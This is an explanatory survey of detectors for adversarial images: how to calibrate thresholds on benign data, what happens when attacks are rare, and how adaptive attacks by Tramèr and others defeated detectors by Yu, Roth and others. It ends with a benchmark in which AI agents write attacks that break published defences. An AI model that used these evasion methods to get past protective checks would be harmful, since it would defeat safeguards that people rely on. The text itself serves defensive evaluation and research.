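A low score suggests a labelling error. Here λ is a weight that Zhao and colleagues set to 1, unrelated to the λ in the Box-Cox transform. Suppose a person has labelled an image "frog", the classifier calls it "cat" with only 0.02 probability for frog, and the label stays "cat" for 50 steps. The score is 0.02 + 1/50 = 0.04, so the person was probably wrong. If frog had a probability of 0.40 and the label stayed "cat" for only 2 steps, the score would be 0.90, and the classifier would more likely be wrong. When the classifier agrees with the person, the score is always above 1, because changing a label takes at least one step. The ranking therefore puts most disagreements first.

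The improvement over existing methods was small. Zhao and colleagues compared their score with CleanLab, which uses the classifier's probabilities to look for labelling errors. Among the 300 most suspicious CIFAR-10 test images, their score found 11 confirmed errors and CleanLab found 10. On MNIST, each found 10 among the top 100. When they planted 1,000 wrong labels in CIFAR-10, 88% of the 1,000 images their score ranked most suspicious were mislabelled, compared with 86.1% for CleanLab. Their method took 0.92 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and CleanLab took 0.046 seconds, though speed matters less here because the defender can check a dataset before using it.

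## What a threshold set on benign data controls

The z-score rule assumes that benign step counts are roughly normal, after a transform if necessary. A defender can avoid that assumption by ranking each new input against a set of benign ones. For example, to reject 10% of benign inputs, the defender scores 1,000 benign images and rejects any new input that scores as more suspicious than about 900 of them. The false alarm rate then stays near 10% as long as future benign inputs resemble those 1,000 images, but this does not control the detection rate, because the threshold is set without adversarial examples.

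### Ranking a new input against benign ones

The exact version of this rule uses a conformal p-value. Let s be the suspicion score of a new input, with higher scores more suspicious, and suppose the defender has scored n benign calibration inputs. Then

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s) / (n + 1),

and the defender rejects the input if p is at most α, the false alarm rate they will accept. The added 1 counts the new input itself. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, use the same form in a test for whole batches of inputs.

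The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that when the new input is benign, every ordering of the n + 1 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so p is at most α with probability at most α. This holds for any classifier, any score and any n, and ties can only lower the false alarm rate. But a small calibration set limits how low α can go. With five benign images, the smallest possible p is 1/6, so a defender who sets α to 10% could never reject anything. They need at least 9 images for a rate of 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

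The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may give a false alarm rate above the target. If scores have no ties and the target is 10%, the actual rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point for sets of 1,000 images and 3 points for sets of 100. At a target of 1%, the standard deviation with 1,000 images is 0.3 points, nearly a third of the target.

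Exchangeability can fail when the defender calibrates on one camera and deploys on another, or chooses the detector's settings using the same images that set the threshold. It can also fail when the calibration images come from the classifier's training set, because the classifier may be more stable on them than on new images. In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) set up their detector with 5,000 benign images from the training set, and warned that the false alarm rate on test images would very probably differ from the chosen rate.

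### The same threshold against different attacks

A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy the conformal guarantee. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it would also catch 10% of adversarial examples, so 10% is a useful baseline for real detectors.

PASA is a noise test with two scores. It adds Gaussian noise to an image and measures how far the logits move. It also measures how far the noise changes a map of which pixels mattered to the label, computed with Integrated Gradients, a method that sums gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with several other detectors that set their thresholds on benign data. These included feature squeezing, MagNet and a noise test by Hu and colleagues that compares class probabilities before and after adding noise. The table gives detection rates on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with each threshold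 set for 10% false alarms on validation images:

| Attack | Feature squeezing | MagNet | Hu and colleagues | PASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% | 56.8% |
| FGSM, 64/255 | 32.9% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 3.1% | 15.0% | 0% | 52.0% |
| PGD, 64/255 | 0.8% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| BIM, 8/255 | 3.6% | 28.9% | 0% | 37.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 52.2% | 87.0% | 18.9% | 99.7% |

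Feature squeezing rejected fewer than 1% of the strongest PGD examples, so they scored as more normal than ordinary photographs. PASA did best on these examples, but on MNIST it detected only 14% of the Carlini-Wagner examples at the same nominal threshold. MagNet's high detection rates came partly from rejecting more benign test images than the threshold was meant to allow.

A defender also can't learn from benign data which end of the score range is suspicious. On MNIST, Bhusal and colleagues found that noise moved the logits of adversarial examples further than those of benign images. On CIFAR-10 they found the reverse, and suggested that adversarial colour images lie so far from the decision boundary that a little more noise hardly affects them. The direction can also depend on the attack. On the CIFAR-10 classifier in the table, the logit score alone had an AUROC of 0.98 for FGSM at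 64/255 and 0.08 for PGD at the same strength. Reversing the score would give 0.92 for PGD but 0.02 for FGSM. A defender with no adversarial examples could set thresholds that reject 5% of benign scores at each end. This keeps the false alarm rate at 10%, but a score must be more extreme to be rejected than with a one-sided threshold.

PASA also depended on more than benign data. Bhusal and colleagues set its threshold on benign data alone, but they tried several noise levels and kept the one that detected best on a validation set containing adversarial examples.

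### When attacks are rare

Experimenters usually test detectors on equal numbers of benign and adversarial inputs, but a deployed system may see very few attacks. Let π be the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and falsely rejects 10% of benign inputs will catch 95 adversarial inputs and reject 9,990 benign ones. Only 95 of its 10,085 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of adversarial and benign inputs, about 90% of its alarms would be real.

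Lowering the false alarm rate helps a great deal if the detection rate stays the same:

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

Lowering the false-positive rate usually lowers the detection rate too. When Bhusal and colleagues tightened PASA's threshold from a 10% to a 1% false-positive rate on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, detection fell from 99.7% to 82.2% for Carlini-Wagner examples and from 52% to 12.8% for PGD examples at 8/255. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, 7.6% of alarms at the stricter threshold would be real for Carlini-Wagner attacks and 1.3% for PGD.

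A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the first example, only 5 adversarial inputs remain among the 89,915 that pass, which reduces their share from one in 1,000 to about one in 18,000. Whether that justifies rejecting a tenth of ordinary inputs depends on how much work each rejection creates. Asking someone to take another photograph takes little effort, but having human reviewers check about 10,000 images to find 95 attacks is a lot of work.

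### Several probes at once

A defender who runs several tests has to decide how many must flag an input before rejecting it. If four independent tests each have a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags a benign input is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The chance that three or more flag it is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴, or 0.4%.

Real tests often raise alarms on the same inputs, which changes these figures. If the four tests always agreed, every voting rule would have a false alarm rate of 10%. The last column gives the highest rate that any pattern of agreement could produce:

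| Alarms needed | Independent tests | Identical tests | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 34% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.4% | 10% | 13% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.01% | 10% | 10% |

Zhao and colleagues' four attack probes on MNIST were mildly correlated. Suppose an input is flagged when at least three probes raise an alarm. At the probes' average false alarm rate of 7.8%, four independent tests would flag 0.18% of benign images. The actual figure was 0.7%, about four times as high. Even so, the rule detected 93.5% of attacks, so if one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 12% of flagged inputs would be real attacks.

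If a defender sets each of four tests to a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the chance that a benign input triggers any of them is at most 10%, however the tests are correlated. Merging the scores into one number and then calibrating that number on benign inputs is usually better, because the calibration data already reflect how often the tests agree. Feature squeezing combines its squeezers this way.

Bhusal and colleagues say in one passage that PASA rejects an input if either of its two scores fails, but in another that it rejects an input only if both fail. If each threshold alone rejects 10% of benign images and the scores are independent, the first rule rejects 19% of them and the second rejects 1%.

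### Comparison with detectors that learn from attacks

Training a detector on adversarial examples gives it information that benign data don't contain, but only about the attacks in the training set. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to a classifier and trained it on one attack. The detector also worked on similar and weaker attacks. The question is how well it works on dissimilar ones.

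*Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested three trained detectors. One estimates how densely benign examples surround an input in the network's feature space, one uses local intrinsic dimension, and one uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from a class average relative to the usual spread. On CIFAR-10, training the detectors only on FGSM examples hardly reduced their ability to detect other attacks. For PGD, the AUROC of the local intrinsic dimension detector fell from 0.916 to 0.896, and the other two barely changed. However, all the attacks used the same small perturbation limit of 4/255, so the unseen attacks were not very different from FGSM.

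Changing the network that the attacker used had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues trained the detectors on attacks against one ImageNet network, ResNet-50, and tested them on examples made against a deeper one, ResNet-101. These are the AUROCs for PGD:

| Detector | Examples made on ResNet-50 | Examples made on ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.972 | 0.600 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.975 | 0.763 |
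| Mahalanobis distance | 0.977 | 0.770 |
| Length of the expected perturbation score | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Full method of Zhang and colleagues | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last two rows use the expected perturbation score, which relies on a diffusion model. This is a network trained to remove noise from images, so it can estimate the direction in which a small change would make an image look more natural. Zhang and colleagues add several levels of noise to an image, estimate this direction at each level and average the results. The simpler detector uses only the length of the average. The full method compares the average with those of a set of natural images, using a similarity measure built on a neural network.

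These scores do not depend on the classifier, so they test whether an image looks natural, not whether its label is stable. This also explains why changing the network made so little difference. Examples made on one network often fail to fool another, and a detector that uses the classifier's features may then have little to detect, which could partly explain the drop in the first three rows. The simpler score was not always better. On an L2 version of BIM against ResNet-50, its AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.978 for kernel density.

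Some tests of trained detectors do not include unseen attacks. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that records which parts of a network become active and how they connect, then classifies the resulting graph. For each CIFAR-10 attack, they trained the detector on 800 benign and 800 adversarial graphs and tested it on 200 of each. When the training and test attacks were the same, accuracy and AUROC were above 96%. They also trained one detector on a mixture of attacks, and point out that this does not test unseen attacks because the detector has seen examples of every kind. A third protocol tests unseen attacks by training on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and testing on attacks that don't, and then the reverse.

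Ben Hmida and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on CIFAR-10, ten times the common limit, which probably makes tampering easier to detect. They also report detection at a 1% false alarm rate, but that is only two of their 200 benign test images.

Trained detectors have an advantage on attacks like those in their training data. The detector trained by He and colleagues, for example, caught nearly all new examples of the attack it had trained on but missed most OptMargin examples. A benign-only detector can't overfit to particular attacks, but it can still fail on some. On CIFAR-10 examples from an L2 version of PGD with a limit of 64/255, PASA was the best of the five benign-only detectors that Bhusal and colleagues tested, with an AUROC no higher than 0.59.

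### Testing a batch instead of one input

Zhou and colleagues' detector tests recent inputs in batches rather than one at a time. It measures the difference between a batch and a reference set of clean images to test whether both could come from the same distribution. If the batch is clean, the labels "reference" and "batch" are interchangeable. The defender therefore shuffles these labels many times, recomputes the difference each time and rejects the batch if the original difference is among the largest 5%. As with a conformal p-value, the chance of rejecting a clean batch is then at most 5%.

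One of USAD's two statistics is a noise test. It adds Gaussian noise to every image, records how the classifier's internal features vary, and compares the pattern in the batch with the pattern in the reference set. The other compares how widely the features spread from one image to another, with no added noise. The table shows how often each rejected a batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images that contained different numbers of PGD examples with a limit of 4/255:

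| Adversarial images in the batch | Noise statistic | Spread statistic | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 35.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 14.2% | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 77.8% | 35.0% |
| 0 | 5.6% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

With 10 adversarial images in the batch, the noise statistic's detection rate was barely above its false alarm rate. Most of USAD's power on mixed batches came from the spread of the features, which doesn't measure label stability. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, only about 5% of 50-image batches would contain an adversarial image, and those would usually contain just one. The method is better suited to detecting a burst of attacks than an isolated one, and Zhou and colleagues recommend it as a monitor that can trigger other checks.

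### Which benign inputs raise alarms

A detector with an overall false alarm rate of 10% can have very different rates on different kinds of benign input. If 90% of benign inputs are easy and trigger alarms 5% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and trigger them 55% of the time, the overall rate is still 10%. When a detector rejects inputs whose labels are unstable, the hard inputs are those near a decision boundary.

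*Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) illustrates this with a university that uses ten equally accurate models to assess applicants. All ten accept Alice, and would still accept her if her grade average were 0.01 higher or lower. They split five to five on Mike. Mary's application is the same as Mike's except that her average is 0.01 higher, and all ten accept her. Agreement between the models therefore doesn't distinguish Mary from Alice, even though lowering Mary's average by 0.01 would split the models five to five.

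To identify such cases, Singh and colleagues train several similar models and create variants of the input by moving it part of the way towards nearby training examples. They then measure how well the models agree with one another and how steady each model is across the variants. The method closely resembles model mutation and noise tests, but its purpose is to find ambiguous inputs and send them to a person for review. A stability detector could reject Mary's application even though nobody has tampered with it. An alarm indicates that the label is fragile, which may be a good reason to withhold it, but doesn't establish the cause.

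Test sets often leave out many of these inputs. Bhusal and colleagues tested only benign images that the classifier labelled correctly. Their CIFAR-100 classifier, which sorts small photographs into 100 classes, labelled only 64.4% of the test images correctly. If a detector rejected 10% of the correctly labelled images and 40% of the mislabelled ones, its false alarm rate on all benign images would be about 21%. A detector that rejects outputs for moving too little would affect different people, because it would wrongly reject the most stable benign inputs.

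Unfamiliar inputs can also be mistaken for tampered ones. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that a classifier's confidence scores are less stable under small changes when the input is unlike its training data. Its detector searches for the small change that lowers the score most, and uses that lowest score to recognise unfamiliar inputs. This search is essentially an attack, so a defender who uses a similar one to look for tampering may reject a photograph merely because it shows something new.

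A modest shift in benign inputs can undo the calibration. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed and the defender sets the threshold to reject 10% of them. If a new camera or a change in the weather moves every score half a standard deviation toward rejection, the false alarm rate rises to 22%. A full standard deviation raises it to 39%. This problem can't be detected in tests that draw calibration and evaluation images from the same collection. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless shifts can also trigger USAD, because it tests for any difference in the properties it measures. In their experiment with one benign shift, USAD's statistics still separated the shifted batches from adversarial ones. That could help an investigator identify the cause of an alarm, but the 5% guarantee covers only batches from the same distribution as the reference set.

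The defender can recalibrate on recent inputs, but some of those may be adversarial. Suppose the defender wants to reject 10% of benign inputs, and 50 of the latest 1,000 inputs are attacks that all look more suspicious than any benign input. A threshold that rejects the top 100 inputs rejects only 50 of the 950 benign ones, or 5.3%. This threshold is more lenient than the defender intended, and an attacker who can submit enough obvious attacks could loosen it further before sending a subtler one.

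## Experiments in which the attacker knows about the detector

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and tries to evade it. Researchers simulate adaptive attacks to estimate a detector's worst-case performance. Several detectors that test label stability have failed almost completely against these attacks, including two that had passed adaptive tests run by their own designers.

### What an adaptive test measures

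An experimenter who tests a detector against a fixed attack measures its average detection rate, which is the share of that attack's examples that the detector rejects. An adaptive attacker looks for an allowed change to each image that makes the classifier mislabel it and the detector accept it. The worst-case detection rate is the share of images for which no such change exists.

Nobody can try every change to an input, so an attack only puts an upper limit on the worst-case detection rate. Suppose three attacks each try to get the same ten images past a detector. The first succeeds on images 1 and 2, the second on images 2 and 3, and the third on image 4. Separately, they suggest detection rates of 80%, 80% and 90%. Together, they show that the worst-case rate is at most 60%, and a fourth attack could lower that limit. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the system on the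 result. A failed attack may mean that no suitable input exists or that the search was poor, and the measured detection rate doesn't show which.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially weakened all of them. Nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their own designers. They report that the share of defences that came with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But designers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Surviving a reused attack proves little, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it.

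One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, shows how a failed attack can make a classifier look robust, though it isn't a detector. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps when the input changes very slightly. Gradients then describe only a tiny region around the input, and PGD found adversarial examples mostly by chance. The reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 13.1%, or 50.0% with adversarial training. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random points near the image, these figures fell to 0% and 0.16%. A defender who counted the PGD steps needed to change such a classifier's label would likewise mistake PGD's failure for a stable label.

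If a defence is random, a standard attack averages the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. If the defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, a standard attack runs the real step but computes the gradient as if that step were a similar smooth function, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation.

Randomness can even help the attacker. One of the thirteen defences was so variable that it mislabelled untouched images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier mislabelled it. A detector that draws fresh noise for each submission has a similar weakness. If it rejects a particular adversarial example 95% of the time, and the draws are independent, the example has a 64% chance of being accepted at least once in 20 attempts.

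### Earlier detectors under adaptive attack

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, measured how much two earlier detectors, feature squeezing and one by Feinman and colleagues, depended on the attacker not knowing about them. The Feinman detector combines two scores. The first estimates how densely benign examples surround the input in the network's feature space. The second measures how much the output varies when random parts of the network are switched off, so it is a stability test that changes the classifier. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors in 2017, including this one, which had been considered the most effective of them on MNIST.

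For the adaptive attacks, Yu and colleagues added a term for each of the detector's scores to the attacker's loss. The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 10%, with the lower of two attacks in the last column:

| Detector | Dataset | Oblivious attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 0.8% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 73.7% | 0.0% |
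| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 0.9% |

The detection rates under adaptive attack are far below the false alarm rate, so the adversarial images scored as more normal than untouched ones. Combining several squeezers gave no protection, because the attacker could target all of them at once.

### A detector with two opposing tests

Yu and colleagues designed their own detector to resist an attacker who knows about it. Other papers often cite this work as Hu and colleagues. The noise test listed under that name in Bhusal and colleagues' comparison is the detector's first component. The design relies on two properties of natural images in high dimensions: random noise rarely changes their labels, but a gradient attack can change them in a few steps. Noise is more likely to change the label of an adversarial example just past the decision boundary. If the attacker pushes the example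 deeper into the wrong class to withstand noise, a gradient attack should need more steps to change its label.

The detector computes three numbers for an input x, where h(x) is the list of class probabilities:

- Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + η)‖₁, the total change in the probabilities after adding Gaussian noise η
- Kₜ, the number of steps an attack needs to change the label to a particular other class
- Kᵤ, the number of steps an attack needs to change it to any other class

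The detector rejects the input if any of the three values is above its threshold. High step counts are therefore suspicious, whereas Attack as Defense flags low ones. This detector rejects an input that keeps its label for hundreds of steps, which Attack as Defense accepts. If the label changes after one step, Attack as Defense rejects the input, but this detector relies on the noise test to catch it.

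An experiment with 1,000 ImageNet photographs showed the conflict between the two properties. When the attacker only tried to fool the classifier, Δ stayed high and the noise test separated adversarial images from real ones perfectly. When the attacker also tried to reduce Δ, its values began to overlap with those of real images after about 100 steps and then fell below them. At almost the same point, Kₜ began to rise above its usual range for real images. After 400 steps, the middle parts of the Kₜ distributions for real and adversarial images barely overlapped.

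The full adaptive attack has to keep Δ and both step counts low. A step count is a whole number and has no gradient, so Yu and colleagues replaced it with a smooth substitute. They took a single gradient step from the adversarial image towards another class and measured how close the classifier then was to choosing that class. If it is close, the image should change label within a step or two.

They ran the attack with two loss functions and three learning rates, which set how far the attacker moves at each step. These are the ImageNet detection rates for the PGD loss, with every threshold set to give 20% false alarms:

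| Attacker's learning rate | Noise test alone | Kₜ alone | All three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

Raising the learning rate helped the attacker pass the noise test but made it harder to keep the step count low. Attacks using the Carlini-Wagner loss were easier to detect, with a detection rate of at least 68.8%. The worst-case detection rate was therefore 49%, compared with almost zero for feature squeezing. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1, enough to leave visible distortion. With a limit of 0.03, the worst-case detection rate was 57%.

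A system with these results would reject a fifth of its benign inputs and let half the attacks through. At a 10% false alarm rate, the worst-case detection rate fell to 26%. These figures overstate how well the detector would do against a real attacker. Each is an average over all images for one attack setting, but an attacker could try all six settings on every image and keep whichever got through. The detector also took about 5 seconds to check a real image, mainly because computing Kᵤ can require up to 1,000 steps.

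On CIFAR-10, the worst-case detection rate was 37% at a 20% false alarm rate and 19% at 10%. Yu and colleagues warn that this dataset violates both of their assumptions. Their CIFAR-10 classifier could tolerate noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for their ImageNet classifier. CIFAR-10 images also have far fewer dimensions, so they should lie relatively further from the decision boundary. Yu and colleagues recommend using the detector only where both assumptions hold. Results on small images are therefore limited evidence about the detector, though much of the research on stability tests uses such images.

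They also tried attacking the noise test alone, attacking without a target class, and using the Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients. None of these did better than the main attack, which they suggested might be the best possible gradient-based attack.

### Independent re-tests

Tramèr and colleagues found a much better attack the following year. They doubted that an attacker could minimise a loss with four competing terms. They also noticed that in the original experiments, at a limit of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss function and more than 32% with another. The gap is usually a few percentage points.

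The cause was how the code computed each step of the attack. Standard PGD with an L∞ limit uses only the sign of each gradient value, so every step has the same size. This implementation used the gradient itself, whose length can be 0.00001 or less when the classifier's confidence is high and close to 1 when it is low. The attack therefore hardly changed images that the classifier labeled with high confidence.

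The detector counted steps with the same version of PGD, so Kₜ and Kᵤ depended on the classifier's confidence as well as the distance to the boundary. This may explain why Kᵤ was useless on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was extremely confident about clean images and changing their labels took very many steps. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD. Yu and colleagues told them leaving out the sign was intentional.

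Tramèr and colleagues carried out their own attack in two stages rather than optimising all the scores together. They first made a high-confidence adversarial example, which withstands noise but has too high a step count. They then searched along the straight line back to the original image for a point that would pass both tests. With the same size limits that Yu and colleagues had used, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

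The flat boundary model shows why such a point can exist. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.25 and each attack step has length 0.1, as before, and the defender rejects an input if noise flips its label more than once in 1,000 tries or if an attack needs more than 12 steps to change the label. The first rule rejects inputs closer than 0.77 to the boundary, and the second rejects inputs further than 1.2 from it. An adversarial example between these distances passes both tests. An attacker who starts at a distance of 1 on the other side of the boundary can reach that range by changing the input by a total of 1.77 to 2.2.

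The detector also has to accept benign inputs, so the defender can't close this gap without rejecting many of them. Yu and colleagues hoped that real networks would differ from the flat model, and that only natural images could be both stable under noise and close to a boundary. The successful attacks show that adversarial images can also have both properties.

The noise test of Roth and colleagues failed for a related reason. Its score, a rival class's gain under noise, equals the predicted class's lead without noise minus its average lead with noise. The following made-up leads, in logits, show how different attacks affect the score:

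| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, just past the boundary | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| Adversarial, high confidence | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Adversarial, imitating a benign input | 5 | 4.7 | 0.3 |

Examples made with the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 resemble the second row, and PGD examples resemble the third. Roth and colleagues tested an adaptive version of PGD that averaged over the noise. Averaging makes the label more stable, but the attack also makes the lead without noise abnormally high, so the test can still detect it. They reported a detection rate of 71.4% for a standard CIFAR-10 network with perturbations limited to 8/255.

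Tramèr and colleagues changed the attacker's goal from making the wrong class win by as much as possible to making the image's logits match those of a benign image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because running more tests means loosening each threshold to keep the false alarm rate fixed. When the attack also matched the logits under noise, the detection rate fell to 0%. Hosseini and colleagues had independently published a very similar attack in 2019.

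Matching another image's logits is harder when the classifier has had adversarial training, so this attack would probably work less well against such a classifier. Tramèr and colleagues left open how the noise test would perform with it.

A third detector among the thirteen resisted attack better. Yin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class and used adversarial training to make it reject altered images from the other classes. Their adaptive attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, even if the classifier's label meant that a different detector applied. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10 with a 5% false alarm rate, this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the system and from 55% to 37% for another. Robust accuracy here is the share of attacked images that the system labels correctly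 or rejects.

Tramèr and colleagues thought further attacks were unlikely to lower these figures much, because the defence was simple and had no obvious problem with its gradients. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding random restarts lowered its result by only about one more percentage point. Such checks make a failed attack stronger evidence of robustness, but they don't prove it. Even the better system did worse than ordinary adversarial training.

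Twelve of the thirteen teams of designers confirmed the new results were accurate, and the other didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues say some versions of the underlying ideas might improve robustness, but the re-tests show that the original evidence was too weak to establish that they do.

### The self-test of Attack as Defense

Zhao and colleagues knew of these results when they published Attack as Defense in 2021, and considered two ways an adaptive attacker might defeat it. The first is to make attack cost part of the attacker's loss:

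J′(x) = J(x) + β · max(C − cost(x), 0),

where J is the original loss, which the attacker minimises, and cost(x) is the attack cost of x, in steps. C is the count the attacker wants to reach, such as the detector's threshold, and β sets how much the count matters. Below C the attacker pays a penalty, and above it the extra term vanishes.

Zhao and colleagues dismissed this attack as infeasible and didn't test it. They argued that gradient methods can't minimise J′ because the step count isn't differentiable, and that a method without gradients would take too long because it would have to run an attack inside every step of its search.

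Earlier work had found ways around both problems. The smooth stand-in of Yu and colleagues addresses the first. An attacker facing Attack as Defense would use it in reverse, rewarding inputs whose labels survive a simulated attack step. Yu and colleagues' full adaptive attack took an average of 14 seconds per image. To address the second problem, Tramèr and colleagues ran the whole detector, including its internal attack, at every point they checked. Their first version took several minutes per image, and a binary search made it faster. These methods might work less well against Attack as Defense, but the computing time alone doesn't make them impractical.

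The second approach is to raise κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which also raises the step count. Zhao and colleagues tested values from 0 to 20. They used BIM as the detector's probe and set its threshold with the z-score rule.

On MNIST, they allowed L2 changes of up to 8.4 and combined the detector with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce benign images. If the autoencoder reproduces an input poorly, the system rejects it, which tends to catch large changes:

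| Share of adversarial examples that got through | κ = 0 | κ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% |
| Attack as Defense alone | 0% | about 3% |
| Autoencoder alone | about 21% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

The two detectors complement each other in this test, but the attacker only adjusted κ and did not try to fool the autoencoder. The autoencoder is the same kind of detector as MagNet, which Carlini and Wagner had already shown to be vulnerable in another 2017 paper.

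The experiments may also have stopped just short of the κ at which Attack as Defense becomes easy to evade. In the separate measurements up to κ = 8, the average number of attack steps on MNIST rose by about 5 per unit of κ. If that trend continued, the average would pass 122, the threshold in the main MNIST experiments, at a κ of about 23, where the L2 change would be about 4, less than half the limit. This is only a rough estimate, since the experiments used different classifiers, but it fits the first few examples evading detection at κ = 20.

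On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues combined the detector with an adversarially trained classifier and limited changes to an L2 norm of 1.6. Without the detector, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at κ = 0, 21% at κ = 10, and never at κ = 15 or above, because larger margins required changes above the limit. With the detector, the success rate at κ = 0 fell to 0%.

That comparison is weak evidence about adaptive attackers, because κ = 0 is the setting an attacker would use without knowing about the detector. The better summary is the highest success rate at any κ, which was no more than 3%. This is still a large improvement over the classifier alone. Adding the detector can't help the attacker, because it leaves the classifier unchanged and can only reject inputs. In contrast, some of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied alter the network itself, and combining them with adversarial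 training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone did.

The CIFAR-10 results don't show how the detector would perform with an ordinary classifier, the kind Zhao and colleagues used in their main experiments. When they measured one, the number of attack steps needed to change an adversarial image's label rose from 1.4 at κ = 0 to 24 at κ = 6, where the L2 change was only 0.82. At that rate, it would reach 35, the threshold in the main CIFAR-10 test, at a κ of about 9 and an L2 change of roughly 1.1. That threshold was strict enough to reject about a quarter of benign images.

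Raising κ is also a less efficient way to make an image's label stable than optimising for stability directly, as OptMargin does. In Yu and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, images optimised to withstand noise took more steps than real ones to reach a chosen class. A detector that rejects only images needing few steps might accept them, although Attack as Defense doesn't always count steps to a chosen class. The κ test therefore doesn't show how the detector performs in the worst case.

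### Adaptive tests by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues said that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. Their example was AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that runs without manual tuning. It had only partly succeeded against two of the defences they broke completely, and it did not apply directly to many others, including detectors.

AI agents can automate attacks in a different way, by reading a defence's code, writing an attack for it and revising the attack when it fails. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well they do this. It contains 51 implementations of published image defences, in the often messy code that researchers released, and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image.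 It breaks the defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images.

The preprint, from March 2025, followed agents through four stages. The best agent on the published code used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Stage | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier correctly | 31 |
| Compute gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a working one-step attack | 13 |
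| Break the defence with an iterative attack | 11 |

Many failures were ordinary programming problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that it didn't contain. Other failures came from steps that had no gradient, or from gradients that didn't lead towards adversarial examples, and the agent never found a fix for the second problem. A step-counting detector creates both of these gradient problems for an attacker.

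In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, up from 21% for the best agent in the preprint. A group of agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures understate what current agents can do.

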